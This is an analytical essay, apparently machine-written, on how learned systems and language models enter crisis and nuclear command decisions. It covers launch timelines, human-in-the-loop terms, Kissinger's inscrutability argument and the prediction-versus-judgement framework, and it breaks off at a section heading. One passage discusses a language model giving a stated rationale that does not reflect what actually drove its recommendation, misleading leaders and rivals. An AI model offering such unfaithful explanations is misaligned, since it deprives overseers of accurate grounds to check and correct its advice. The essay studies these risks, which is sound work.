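# Machine-Speed Strategic Decisions and Human Judgement in Crises

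## How crisis decisions are made and where learned systems enter them

In an international crisis, a government must judge what its adversary intends, what the current situation is and what each response would lead to. Such judgements are called strategic assessments when they are made at the level where leaders choose between war and peace. Computers have fed information into these assessments since the 1950s. In the 2020s, governments began to use, or at least test, software that also predicts an adversary's next move, ranks threats and drafts courses of action. This software can work at machine speed, a pace of sensing, assessing and acting that is too fast for a person to examine each step.

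Analysts disagree about the consequences. Some fear that statistical patterns will displace the reasons leaders ought to have for going to war. Others expect easier prediction to make the human part of the decision more valuable. Still others regard human review as the weak point, because people delay and panic. The dispute is about meaningful human judgement, which here means a decision that a person makes with enough time, information, understanding and authority to have decided otherwise for reasons of their own. How much room a leader has for such judgement depends on the steps that come before the decision. Those steps are easiest to follow in the nuclear case, where outsiders have reconstructed them almost to the minute.

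### From sensor to order

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state receives warning of nuclear attack, decides what to do and orders weapons into use. Americans usually call it nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The US system grew piecemeal. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, trace it to a line of 57 Arctic radar stations that the United States and Canada began in 1955 to detect Soviet bombers, and to one of the first computer networks, which connected the centres controlling interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles. By 1957 the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and the Arctic radars could not detect it. Satellites and new radars followed. The system now has more than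 250 components. It must always carry out a president's launch order, whatever the conditions, and never allow a launch without one, a requirement known as "always/never".

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline of what would happen after a Russian missile launch. The timeline is one expert's reconstruction. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who campaigned against keeping weapons ready for quick launch. Its main steps match the account that the Congressional Research Service gives US legislators.

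An infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a rising missile in about a minute and transmits the data to warning teams at several headquarters. But stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

By the fourth minute, the teams at North American Aerospace Defense Command and at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. Medium or high confidence triggers a call to the president and an emergency conference with whichever advisers the operators can reach. The assessment depends on a cross-check called dual phenomenology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the warning system draws on two independent sources that work by different physical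 principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so a glitch that affects one is unlikely to affect the other. But on Blair's timeline the ground radars detect the missiles between the tenth and the fifteenth minute, by which time the president has already heard the options.

In the ninth minute, STRATCOM's commander begins a briefing of about a minute, describing to the president the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, mainly civilian casualties in Russia, and recommending a response. Planners wrote these responses months or years earlier, so much of the thinking about what a strike would achieve has already been done. The president can ask for a new plan only if there is time.

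The president alone then decides. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the decision, although officers who doubt that an order is lawful may consult the president and seek to change it. On Blair's timeline, deliberation can last until the seventeenth minute. The defence secretary and the other senior figures on the line only listen unless the president asks for their views, and in exercises and real events some have failed to join in time.

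Execution is the most mechanical part. The president proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon's war room sends out a launch order about half the length of a tweet. Missile crews check the order's authentication codes, set their targets and unlock the weapons. Land-based missiles leave their silos from about minute 22, and the first Russian warheads explode on American soil about five minutes later. Even so, Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

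### The minutes left to a leader

The time pressure comes from launch on warning, a posture that allows a state to retaliate after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. The United States calls its version "launch under attack". According to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017), the timeline dates from the Cold War, when the United States wanted to be able to fire its land-based missiles before incoming warheads reached them.

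According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Blair's timeline leaves about seven minutes for deliberation. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service give the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time officers need to rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles. These are all calculations about an event that has never happened, and they assume the 30-minute flight. If a submarine's missiles landed after fifteen minutes, they would strike before the launch order in Blair's sequence had left the Pentagon.

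A president does not have to meet the deadline. Submarines at sea might well survive an attack, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so the president could retaliate later. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, waiting to strike back with whatever forces remain gives the president and advisers time to understand events and lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm, though any nuclear detonation on US territory would be a catastrophe. Congress was concerned enough to ask for a study of ways to lengthen the decision time, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out at the Institute for Defense Analyses (*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*).

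Critics of the prompt option note that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, any of which could have led to nuclear war if a president had responded within half an hour. Defenders reply, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, that no president is likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed responses strengthens deterrence. Both sides accept that the option exists and that the system can carry it out, but they disagree about how much pressure it puts on the president, and therefore about how much a faster assessment would help. The seconds that software saves matter mainly if the president intends to launch before impact.

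Most decisions to go to war are made more slowly anyway. A nuclear exchange that grew out of a conventional war in Europe might allow more time, and so would an American decision to use nuclear weapons first. In such cases, working out what the other side is trying to do is harder than detecting a missile, and much of the new prediction software addresses that problem.

### Written rules and fitted models

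Software is already used at every step of the sequence, and older software follows rules that a person wrote. For example, a programmer might set a warning computer to raise an alert whenever a heat source climbs above ten kilometres and stays brighter than a certain level for forty seconds (the numbers are invented). If the alert is false, an engineer can find the line of code responsible and question whether forty seconds was too short.

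A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. To build one for the same job, engineers would collect a large number of past sensor tracks and label each one "missile" or "not a missile". A fitting procedure would then repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs matched the labels as closely as the procedure could make them. For a new track, the model would return a score, such as 0.93, reflecting how closely the track resembles the missiles in the data. Nobody would choose a cut-off of ten kilometres or forty seconds. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The aim was to reduce false tracks.

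*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) argues that the practical difference between rule-based systems and neural networks is whether people can retrace a decision. A rule-based system applies the same rules each time, so its results are consistent. Neural networks, the most common learned systems today, recognise patterns in a way that is difficult to follow, and Messmer adds that their decisions are not necessarily repeatable. The difficulty of following them is the more serious problem, because engineers can usually set up a network to give the same output for the same input. They have much more trouble extracting a reason that an officer could check in the time available, such as "the object was too slow".

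Language models are learned systems too. Developers train them on very large quantities of text, and the models generate new text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A missile filter does one job, whereas a single language model can summarise an intelligence report, guess at a rival's motives and draft a plan of operations. This breadth appeals to planners, but it also makes the models harder to test, because no list of labelled examples covers everything a staff officer might ask.

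### Who approves, and two routes to war

Military writers describe human control by where a person stands in relation to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person in the loop, the system cannot act until that person approves. A person on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. A person out of the loop has no part in what the system does once it is running. An air-defence battery, for example, could wait for an operator to authorise each shot, fire unless the operator cancels, or shoot at anything that enters its zone after the crew has switched it on and left.

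The terms specify who can approve or stop an action, but not how long that person has, what information reaches them or whether they understand it. The Congressional Research Service reports that General Anthony Cotton, a former head of STRATCOM, promised that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop. The two promises are compatible under these definitions, but whether they allow meaningful human judgement depends on who gets the time that the acceleration saves.

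Most public argument about military AI concerns weapons and targets in wars that have already begun. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) instead describe two ways existing AI systems could affect the decision to start a war.

One way learned systems can enter crisis decisions is through automated self-defence, where a system acts by itself and its action amounts to a resort to war. Autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles from two navies might react to each other and set off an exchange that neither government wanted, or a program might answer a cyberattack with a counterattack of its own. People would have made a decision of sorts, but earlier, when they fixed what the system could do and set it running.

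The other route is through decision-support systems, which give people warnings, predictions or recommended actions but do not act themselves. Human leaders remain the final arbiters, but Erskine and Miller add that such systems might displace some of the people further down the chain. In the nuclear sequence, a president could be fully in the loop, with sole authority, while software produced the confidence rating at minute four, the estimate of what the enemy would do next and the shortlist of responses. Much of the judgement behind the president's approval might then come from software.

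### Adoption by late 2026

Outsiders can see only part of what governments have adopted. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy on the US National Security Council, calls the integration of AI into each country's military "a well-kept secret". The public record includes systems in use, prototypes and sales material, which deserve very different degrees of trust.

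In June 2026 the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also say that US forces used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war against Iran. This is evidence about how the United States fought, including how it chose targets, but not about how it decided to go to war. So far, AI is linked to decisions to go to war only indirectly, because it helps to collect and analyse the intelligence that leaders rely on.

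Companies have offered planning tools built on language models since late 2024. In November of that year, the AI company Anthropic partnered with the data firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to supply its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. In the same month, Meta opened its Llama models to such agencies, and Scale AI introduced Defense Llama, a version it advertised for "planning military or intelligence operations and understanding adversary vulnerabilities". OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril formed a partnership in December, focused initially on air defence. Erskine and Miller take these agreements as support for their view that a more direct role for AI in decisions on war is "imminent and inevitable". The agreements show that officials can obtain the tools and that suppliers want them used for high-level planning. However, the descriptions of what the tools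 achieve come from the companies' own announcements, which include no example of a model informing a decision on war or peace.

Software that forecasts an opponent's attacks has reached trials. Contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested such a system, built to predict Taliban attacks, and so has the company Rhombus Power. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Rhombus won a $200 million contract from the US Air Force for a strategic decision-making platform, and that its product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. General Stanley McChrystal, an adviser to the firm, has written that it foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security apparatus did. The contract shows that the Air Force is interested, but the accuracy rate of about 78 per cent is very weak evidence of how useful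 the product is, because a correct forecast that a quiet border will stay quiet counts as much as a correct forecast of an invasion. To judge the product, an outsider would need to know what it predicted, how far ahead, and how often it missed rare but important events.

American early-warning systems are semi-automated. As Agahi describes, they detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. The learned systems she discusses are mostly proposals or works in progress. Northrop's missile filter was in development in 2024, and by September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and pick out connections analysts might miss.

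Nuclear command itself has changed least, although the United States has an opportunity to change it as it replaces much of the NC3 system. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034, including upkeep. Scharre and Depp mention one area of progress, the use of AI in the system's cybersecurity. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported that in August 2026 STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, listed the integration of AI among the Pentagon's current modernisation efforts, but the list does not show which functions he meant.

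Chris McGuire, who worked on the subject at the White House, thinks the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) is profoundly wrong. He told ChinaTalk that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" because of what it can do for warning and detection, and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. That separation is harder to maintain in a crisis, because a president with a few minutes to decide knows hardly anything about the attack except what the warning system reports.

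Evidence about China is less direct. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that AI is central to China's latest five-year plan, and lists intelligence analysis, decision support and command and control among the military advantages AI offers. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He was drawing on American and Israeli strikes in Iran, so his remark is better evidence of what China expects from AI than of what equipment it has. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related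 systems. Public evidence does not support a stronger claim than that. The two governments agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it unclear in November whether either had taken any step in line with that statement.

Russia has the best-known precedent for automation, but there is little public evidence of what has followed it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to make sure that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not establish a link with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official at the controls. This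 was a fixed rule that did not need a learned system, and a human still had to decide whether to launch. Perimeter automated the transfer of authority to someone who would have had little information and nobody to consult. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that Russia could go on to automate the launch itself, but they do not claim that it has done so.

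## The view that learned systems would replace reasons with patterns

Perimeter transferred launch authority under a fixed rule, so anyone who knew the rule could have explained why a lower-level official controlled the missiles. A learned system may give its users no such rule. The best-known argument that this would change strategy itself is in *The Age of AI* (2021), by Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

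Their argument draws on games. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and won with moves that grandmasters had never considered. In its introduction to *Machines Don't Blink* (2021), an extract from the book, Newsweek wrote that such programs develop "not-quite-human concepts" of the games they play. It also mentioned an MIT program that found a new antibiotic from patterns people had missed. People could check both results without understanding them, because AlphaZero won its games and a laboratory can test an antibiotic on bacteria. A government cannot test a strategy for a nuclear crisis in that way before relying on it.

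Kissinger worried that people would start from conclusions without knowing why they hold. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture*, he contrasted the Enlightenment, when reason governed how people saw the world, with algorithms that give extraordinary results "for which one does not know how they come about". Nye (2021), a political scientist who reviewed the book, took its warning to be that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason.

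In a crisis, a strategy that nobody can explain would be hard to debate, to interpret and to negotiate over. Suppose a planning model advises a government to pull two submarines out of a strait and put its bombers on alert. If ministers are told only that this option scored highest, they can accept or reject the plan, but they cannot argue about it or drop the part that rests on a mistake. The rival government sees submarines leaving and bombers fuelling, and has to guess whether this is a concession or preparation for an attack. If its ambassador asks, the first government's diplomats have no answer they can vouch for. They would also struggle to negotiate an end to the alert in return for something else, because they do not know what the alert was meant to achieve.

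Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* quotes passages from the book on how hard it would be for a rival to predict an AI. Traditional strategy assumed a human adversary whose conduct fitted "within a recognizable framework". An AI that flies an aircraft or scans for targets follows a logic that may be "inscrutable to an adversary and unsusceptible to traditional signals and feints". Even the state that owns such a weapon may not know "exactly what it will do in a given situation". These examples come from the battlefield. When an AI advises a president, a person still decides whether to act on the advice, and can refuse if they do not understand it.

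*The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Gardels's sympathetic account of the book, contrasts this with the later Cold War. American and Soviet leaders were in constant contact, and arms control agreements let each side count the other's warheads and launchers. Nobody can count the abilities of a program like that, so each side guesses at the balance of power and arms itself against the worst case.

### From deterrence to delegation

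The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deterrence depends on each side being able to read the other's reasons.
2. Learned systems produce outputs without reasons that people can check.
3. Machine speed takes away the time people would need to reconstruct the reasons themselves.
4. So a government that delegates its strategic assessments to such systems gives up what made restraint possible.

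The claim about deterrence is mainly conceptual. A threat to retaliate works only on someone who can weigh it and choose to hold back. *The Metamorphosis*, an essay on Kissinger's website, describes deterrence as "predicated on the rationality of parties" and on weapons that an enemy could neutralise only through a deliberate act of self-destruction. But a government can be deterred without following all of its rival's reasoning. It needs to know what would bring retaliation and to believe that holding back will keep it safe. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, shares the overall view but describes nuclear deterrence as a "perceptual dance" in which each side keeps the other guessing and leaves something to chance. Deterrence can therefore tolerate some obscurity, and may benefit from it. Obscurity is more dangerous when it hides the conditions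 for retaliation, or when a state's own leaders cannot tell what their forces will do next.

The claim about speed is empirical, and its truth depends on the decision. A president considering a launch under attack would have only minutes, too few to examine a recommendation in detail. A cabinet deciding whether to join a conventional war may have weeks. It could ask its own analysts whether the recommendation made sense, and wait if they were unsure.

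An article in Military Strategy Magazine includes a fictional scene set in a fast-moving crisis. An officer called Rostova, working with a system called ARGUS, recoils from military action that could start a wider war in Europe. She asks for a ground unit to confirm the situation by eye, but jamming has cut off all contact. A newly arrived colleague points out that ARGUS "was almost always right" in training. With no means of checking, the officers must rely on the system's record instead of reasons. A good record is evidence, and people trust many instruments on that basis alone, but it is most useful when the new case resembles the old ones, and nothing like Rostova's situation had happened before.

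The conclusion also assumes that people's ability to question reasons kept past crises from ending in war. Johnson's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 overrode an automated warning after the system mistook light reflecting off clouds for a missile. The case shows that human doubt can stop an error, but not how often it has done so or how often human fear has made a crisis worse.

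### Two forms of inference

The most disputed premise is that learned systems give no checkable reasons. Some writers defend it by arguing that these systems perform the wrong kind of inference.

Induction generalises from cases, as a missile filter does from past sensor tracks. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, goes from a puzzling fact to whatever would best account for it. Petrov's computer reported an attack, and he judged that a fault explained the report better than an attack did.

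Hunter and Bowen argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that war demands abductive logic, that machine learning relies on inductive logic, and that one cannot substitute for the other. More data or computing power would therefore not solve the problem. They call predictions that AI will assist or make command decisions "dangerously wrong".

Johnson reaches a similar conclusion from the work of John Boyd, an American military theorist who described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"). Armed forces often treat the loop as an argument for speed. Johnson thinks the most important step is orientation, where people use their culture, their experience and the circumstances to make sense of what they observe, and that faster observation means little without it. He accepts that AI can help with logistics, satellite navigation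 and sorting open-source intelligence. But AI excels at games with fixed rules, while an enemy in war changes the rules or invents new ones, and there is so little data on nuclear war that developers would have to rely on simulations. Johnson also lists questions he thinks machines handle badly, such as when a state should step back from the brink and which interests are worth soldiers' lives.

The argument from inference is weaker than these writers suggest. Johnson at one point defines induction as "inference from general rules", which is closer to deduction, an awkward slip in an argument that depends on distinguishing kinds of inference. A bigger problem is that "inductive" describes how engineers fit a model to data, which does not determine what the fitted model can do. People learn from experience too, and nobody concludes that they can only extrapolate from it. Johnson confines himself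 to "narrow", task-specific AI, and Hunter and Bowen equate machine learning with narrow AI. That description fits a missile filter, but a language model can produce several explanations for a puzzling intelligence report and rank them. Evaluators can test how good the explanations are, so the claim that more data and computing power will never help is a prediction that evidence could overturn. This objection does not answer Johnson's question about soldiers' lives, which is about what a government should value.

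The view also combines two different fears. Kissinger and his co-authors worried about machines that find winning strategies nobody can understand, while Hunter and Bowen doubt that machines can do strategy at all. Both fears count against delegation, but better machine performance would answer Hunter and Bowen's doubt and make Kissinger's problem worse. Some advocates of using advanced AI to shape strategic decisions acknowledge that problem, writing in War on the Rocks that commanders would become the agents of the AI's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". Such a commander would be in the loop but would have little except the machine's record to judge the strategy by.

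### When a model writes out its reasons

Language models seem to refute the complaint that learned systems give no reasons. Unlike a chess program, which returns only a move, a language model can give a page of argument with its recommendation, and many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the submarine example, a minister could ask the model why the boats should leave and would get a reply in clear prose.

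Erskine and Miller think language models' prose is misleading. The models may appear to deliberate, exercise judgement and reflect critically on themselves, they write, but "possess none of these capacities". On their account, the models only predict likely text, so a false output is not even a mistake. The models "always make things up", and what they make up sometimes matches reality. Erskine and Miller worry most that leaders who take an output for the product of careful and even ethical deliberation will defer to it more readily, and may persuade themselves that the machine can bear some of the responsibility for a war.

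Their description of the models is too simple. Developers now also train models with rewards for correct or approved answers, and a system that predicts the next step of a sound argument may need to compute something close to the argument. Whether that computation counts as deliberation depends partly on how the word is defined. The concern about leaders does not depend on the answer, because fluent prose looks much the same whether or not reasoning produced it. A small example is the US Army War College Press's foreword to *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph on AI in military command. According to the foreword, advantage will not come from "replacing military judgment with faster computation". The foreword is followed by a note that the text "was created with AI assistance", and a reader cannot tell from the prose which sentences began as a person's considered opinion.

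A more specific rejoinder is that a stated rationale may not be what produced the answer. A model generates its explanation the way it generates all its text, by continuing what came before, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the recommendation. In the submarine example, the stated reason might be the rival's fear of encirclement, when the model made its recommendation because the officer's question had already mentioned withdrawal. An evaluator could test this by removing the mention and asking again. If the recommendation changed, and the original explanation had never referred to the question's wording, the explanation had left out something that mattered. The rejoinder is therefore an empirical claim, which may be true only of some models or types of question.

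The damage an unfaithful explanation does depends on what the government needs it for. In a debate, ministers can judge an argument on its merits. If the explanation cites satellite images of empty barracks, staff can check the images, and the claim may be true even if the system did not base its recommendation on it.

The origin matters much more for signalling and negotiation. A rival that learns the bombers are on alert because of its missile tests will expect the alert to end when the tests do. If something else drove the recommendation, the model may still advise keeping the alert in place, and the explanation will have misled both governments. Human leaders also give reasons that are not their real ones, but they have to keep dealing with the people who heard those reasons, and their colleagues can hold them to what they said.

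A written rationale can also hide what the system left out. Johnson cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that software has power over people's "cognitive intake" when it selects what they see without disclosing what it rejected. Pfaff likewise argues that AI in command systems redistributes thinking across people and machines as well as speeding up existing procedures. A president could read an excellent argument for the best of three responses and never learn of a fourth, which staff could look for if they had a day.

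### Schmidt's line between the battlefield and nuclear weapons

In the passages that Gardels quotes, *The Age of AI* accepted that governments would have to automate some defences, but argued for preventing AI that outpaces human decision-makers from taking "irretrievable actions with strategic consequences". It urged rival powers to agree on methods of "maximizing decision time" during periods of tension, so that leaders would make irrevocable decisions "at a pace conducive to human thought and deliberation".

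Schmidt's position in 2026 is close to this, although he now has a stake in the battlefield side of it because he has founded companies that develop drone technology for Ukraine's defence. He told Gardels in *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* that he expected people to be on the loop in future battles, "not necessarily authorizing each individual shot". He said drone operators have become the most valuable targets in Ukraine, so armies already want to move them further from the fighting. He called the change an algorithmic form of the delegation armies have always practised down the chain of command.

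Johnson's account of command casts doubt on that comparison. He describes mission command, in which senior officers set goals and leave much of the method to subordinates. It works through trust, implicit communication and a shared outlook. A lieutenant can also explain afterwards why she fired, and her commander can use the explanation to decide how much to delegate next time.

Schmidt told Gardels that "the case for AI-driven speed is weakest" for nuclear weapons, because a mistake could end civilisation. He said seventy years of nuclear stability have depended on a few people having a few minutes to question a system's output. He described the danger as a machine that "functions exactly as designed, with bad data, and faster than anyone can stop it". This argument is narrower than the one about inscrutable strategies, and in some ways stronger, because it does not depend on anything being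 hard to explain, and a simple written rule could fail in the same way.

Johnson argues that restricting AI to tactical decisions "will do little to contain or control" its strategic effects, because tactical decisions often have strategic consequences. Schmidt argues that as AI gets better at finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, nuclear powers may lose confidence that they could retaliate after a first strike. A leader who fears losing those weapons has a reason to decide quickly, even if only people can decide to launch.

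## The view that machine prediction makes human judgement more important

Schmidt sorts military decisions by their stakes, giving machines more of the battlefield decisions and leaving nuclear weapons to people. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the security scholar Jon Lindsay instead split each decision into parts. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheap, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that prediction has to be combined with. They conclude that people will matter more in war as armed forces rely more on AI. Johnson, despite his doubts about machines, also thinks that putting AI into military structures at every level may make human decision-makers more important, according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*.

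### Four parts of a decision

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an earlier statement of the view, describes a decision as a combination of data, prediction, judgement and action. If satellites photograph a neighbour's tanks near the border, the photographs are data. Prediction means using the available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether the tanks are there for an exercise or an invasion. Judgement means deciding what each outcome is worth, such as how bad it would be to lose territory, or to start a war by overreacting to an exercise. The action is to move the government's own brigades or leave them where they are.

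*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) uses a weather forecast to illustrate the difference between prediction and judgement. The forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much a person dislikes getting wet and how much they dislike carrying one.

The economic argument is that prediction and judgement are complements, goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more bread and more butter. Similarly, more predictions create more need for judgement, because each one is useful only if someone has decided what to do about it.

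This definition of judgement is much narrower than the everyday one. When Petrov concluded that his computer's warning was false, he was filling in missing information, which Goldfarb and Lindsay would call prediction. Most of a strategic assessment is also prediction in this sense. The definition therefore does not reserve that work for people, and the case for leaving it to them has to be that machines lack good data for it.

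### A worked example

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) presents the formal version of the argument, which is about business decisions. It starts from the standard problem of choosing an action *x* to maximise the expected value of *u(x, θ)*, where *θ* is the true state of the world and *u* is the payoff. Prediction gives information about *θ*. Standard decision theory treats *u* as known, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person has to work it out, which takes time.

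This example applies the model to the border, using invented numbers. The neighbour is equally likely to be exercising or invading. Leaving the brigades in place is worth 6 in either case. Reinforcing the border is worth 10 if it is the right response and 0 if it is the wrong one. Until someone thinks it through, reinforcing is equally likely to be right or wrong in either case, because it might repel an invasion or widen it, and during an exercise it might reassure an ally or provoke the neighbour.

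| What the government has | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Neither prediction nor judgement | 6 |
| Perfect prediction only | 6 |
| Perfect judgement only | 7 |
| Both | 8 |

With prediction alone, the government knows what the neighbour is doing but not whether reinforcement would help. Reinforcing is worth 5 on average, so it leaves the brigades where they are. With judgement alone, it reinforces only if that is right in both cases, and the chance of that is one in four. With both prediction and judgement, it reinforces whenever that is right for the case it actually faces. Judgement therefore adds 1 without prediction and 2 with it.

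The table assumes that judgement is instant. Agrawal and colleagues account for delay with a number between 0 and 1, which is lower when people take longer to work out the payoffs or when delay does more harm. With perfect prediction, stopping to think is worth 8 times that number, so it beats the default of staying put only if the number is above 0.75. A cabinet with weeks to decide might easily pass that threshold, but a president with seven minutes might not. Even perfect prediction would then not justify starting to work out the payoffs during the crisis, and the president would depend on judgements made beforehand.

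Prediction can also substitute for judgement. If people can judge so quickly that they would think through both cases anyway (above about 0.94 in this example), prediction saves them from considering the case that is not happening and makes further improvements in judgement less valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion therefore holds only under some conditions. It also depends on Agrawal and colleagues' unproven assumption that working out payoffs requires human understanding and "is not a prediction problem".

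### Truck parts and mobilising armies

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to replace people where data are plentiful and the goals are agreed, as in logistics and administration. An army's maintenance office, for instance, might have sensor records from thousands of truck engines, including many that failed. Everyone agrees that the trucks should be kept working, and the office can estimate the cost of replacing a part too early. A learned system could predict failures and order the parts, with people checking only the unusual cases.

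When an adversary mobilises near disputed territory, the government has little good data for predicting an attack. There are few past cases, and they involved different leaders with different aims. The adversary may be hiding its preparations or staging them for effect, and may not have decided whether to attack. The government's own ministers may also disagree about how much risk of war the territory is worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay put strategy and command among the tasks with poor data and disputed goals, where they expect people to keep the advantage over machines.

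They expect mixed results elsewhere. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so people would use predictions but put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing them. The most dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, because a machine can then pursue the goal based on a wrong prediction, for example by firing on civilians it has classified as combatants. Missile warning arguably has this combination too, since everyone agrees on what the system should detect but nobody has data from a real nuclear attack.

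### More complicated armies and new targets

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex. More machine predictions mean more decisions about how to use them. Many will fall to junior personnel, who will have to assess the data, understand local politics and sometimes repair the software. More people will then have a say in each decision, which could lead to second-guessing and paralysis. But where leaders can specify in advance exactly what to do in each case, a single judgement can govern thousands of actions, and power moves towards the top.

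Goldfarb and Lindsay also predict that adversaries will attack data and judgement. A rival that knew how the border system worked could feed it false data, or make a real mobilisation look like last year's exercise. It could also act to divide the government from its allies, since a coalition that cannot agree on its goals cannot make much use of good predictions. For this reason they think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, contrary to the usual expectation of quick victories.

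The evidence on complexity is mixed. War on the Rocks argued in 2026 that the Pentagon's harder task is building the policy, workforce and infrastructure to spread AI beyond a few early-adopter offices, which fits the prediction of greater complexity. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future methods, expects the opposite. It says its Next Generation Targeting project "can shrink staff sizes" while tracking and validating more targets. This is a hope for a system that NATO scheduled to begin trials in June 2026, and a smaller targeting staff could still need more engineers, lawyers and data managers elsewhere.

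As for the prediction about targets, research published by the Atlantic Council in March 2026 found that people are the most vulnerable element of military AI, because they are exposed to phishing, manipulation and bias and may lose skills as they delegate tasks. This shows that human judgement is a promising target, but not that AI has led adversaries to attack it more, since spies were deceiving officials long before machine learning.

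### Lindsay's argument from institutions

In a 2023 article, Lindsay argues that the favourable conditions exist in some places and not others because of institutions, the shared rules and procedures that let people cooperate. Companies can collect useful data because they have common technical standards and enforceable agreements about access, and they have procedures for settling their goals. War breaks out where such arrangements are weak. Lindsay therefore expects automation to succeed in the most bureaucratic parts of military life, whatever the quality of the algorithm.

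He tests this against eight conditions for successful machine learning that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out. They include clear feedback on whether a goal was met, no need to explain each decision in detail, and a subject that does not change quickly. War violates most of them. Commanders expect their staff to justify assessments, and enemies change their methods. If AI speeds up war, as many expect, it will make the subject change faster and so undermine one of the conditions that machine learning needs.

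Lindsay uses the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its computing panel because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. He argued that military software becomes reliable when programmers repair it in the field, but a missile defence war would last 30 to 90 minutes and leave no time for repairs. His point about repairs applies to any system that has to work the first time it faces a real attack, although he was writing about an older generation of software.

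Another of Lindsay's claims, that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be, has held up less well. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, a speaker put the number of AI-assisted strikes in that war at more than 13,000 in about 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Although "AI-assisted" could mean many things, the operation was large.

Lindsay could reply that an air campaign is one of the more bureaucratic forms of war, with target lists and approval procedures, and that he expected tactical successes to leave political disputes unresolved. The number of strikes does not show whether those disputes were resolved. But his theory becomes hard to test if every success counts as proof that the task was institutionalised. A fair test would rate how institutionalised different tasks were before they were automated, then compare the results of automating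 them.

### When a system ranks the options

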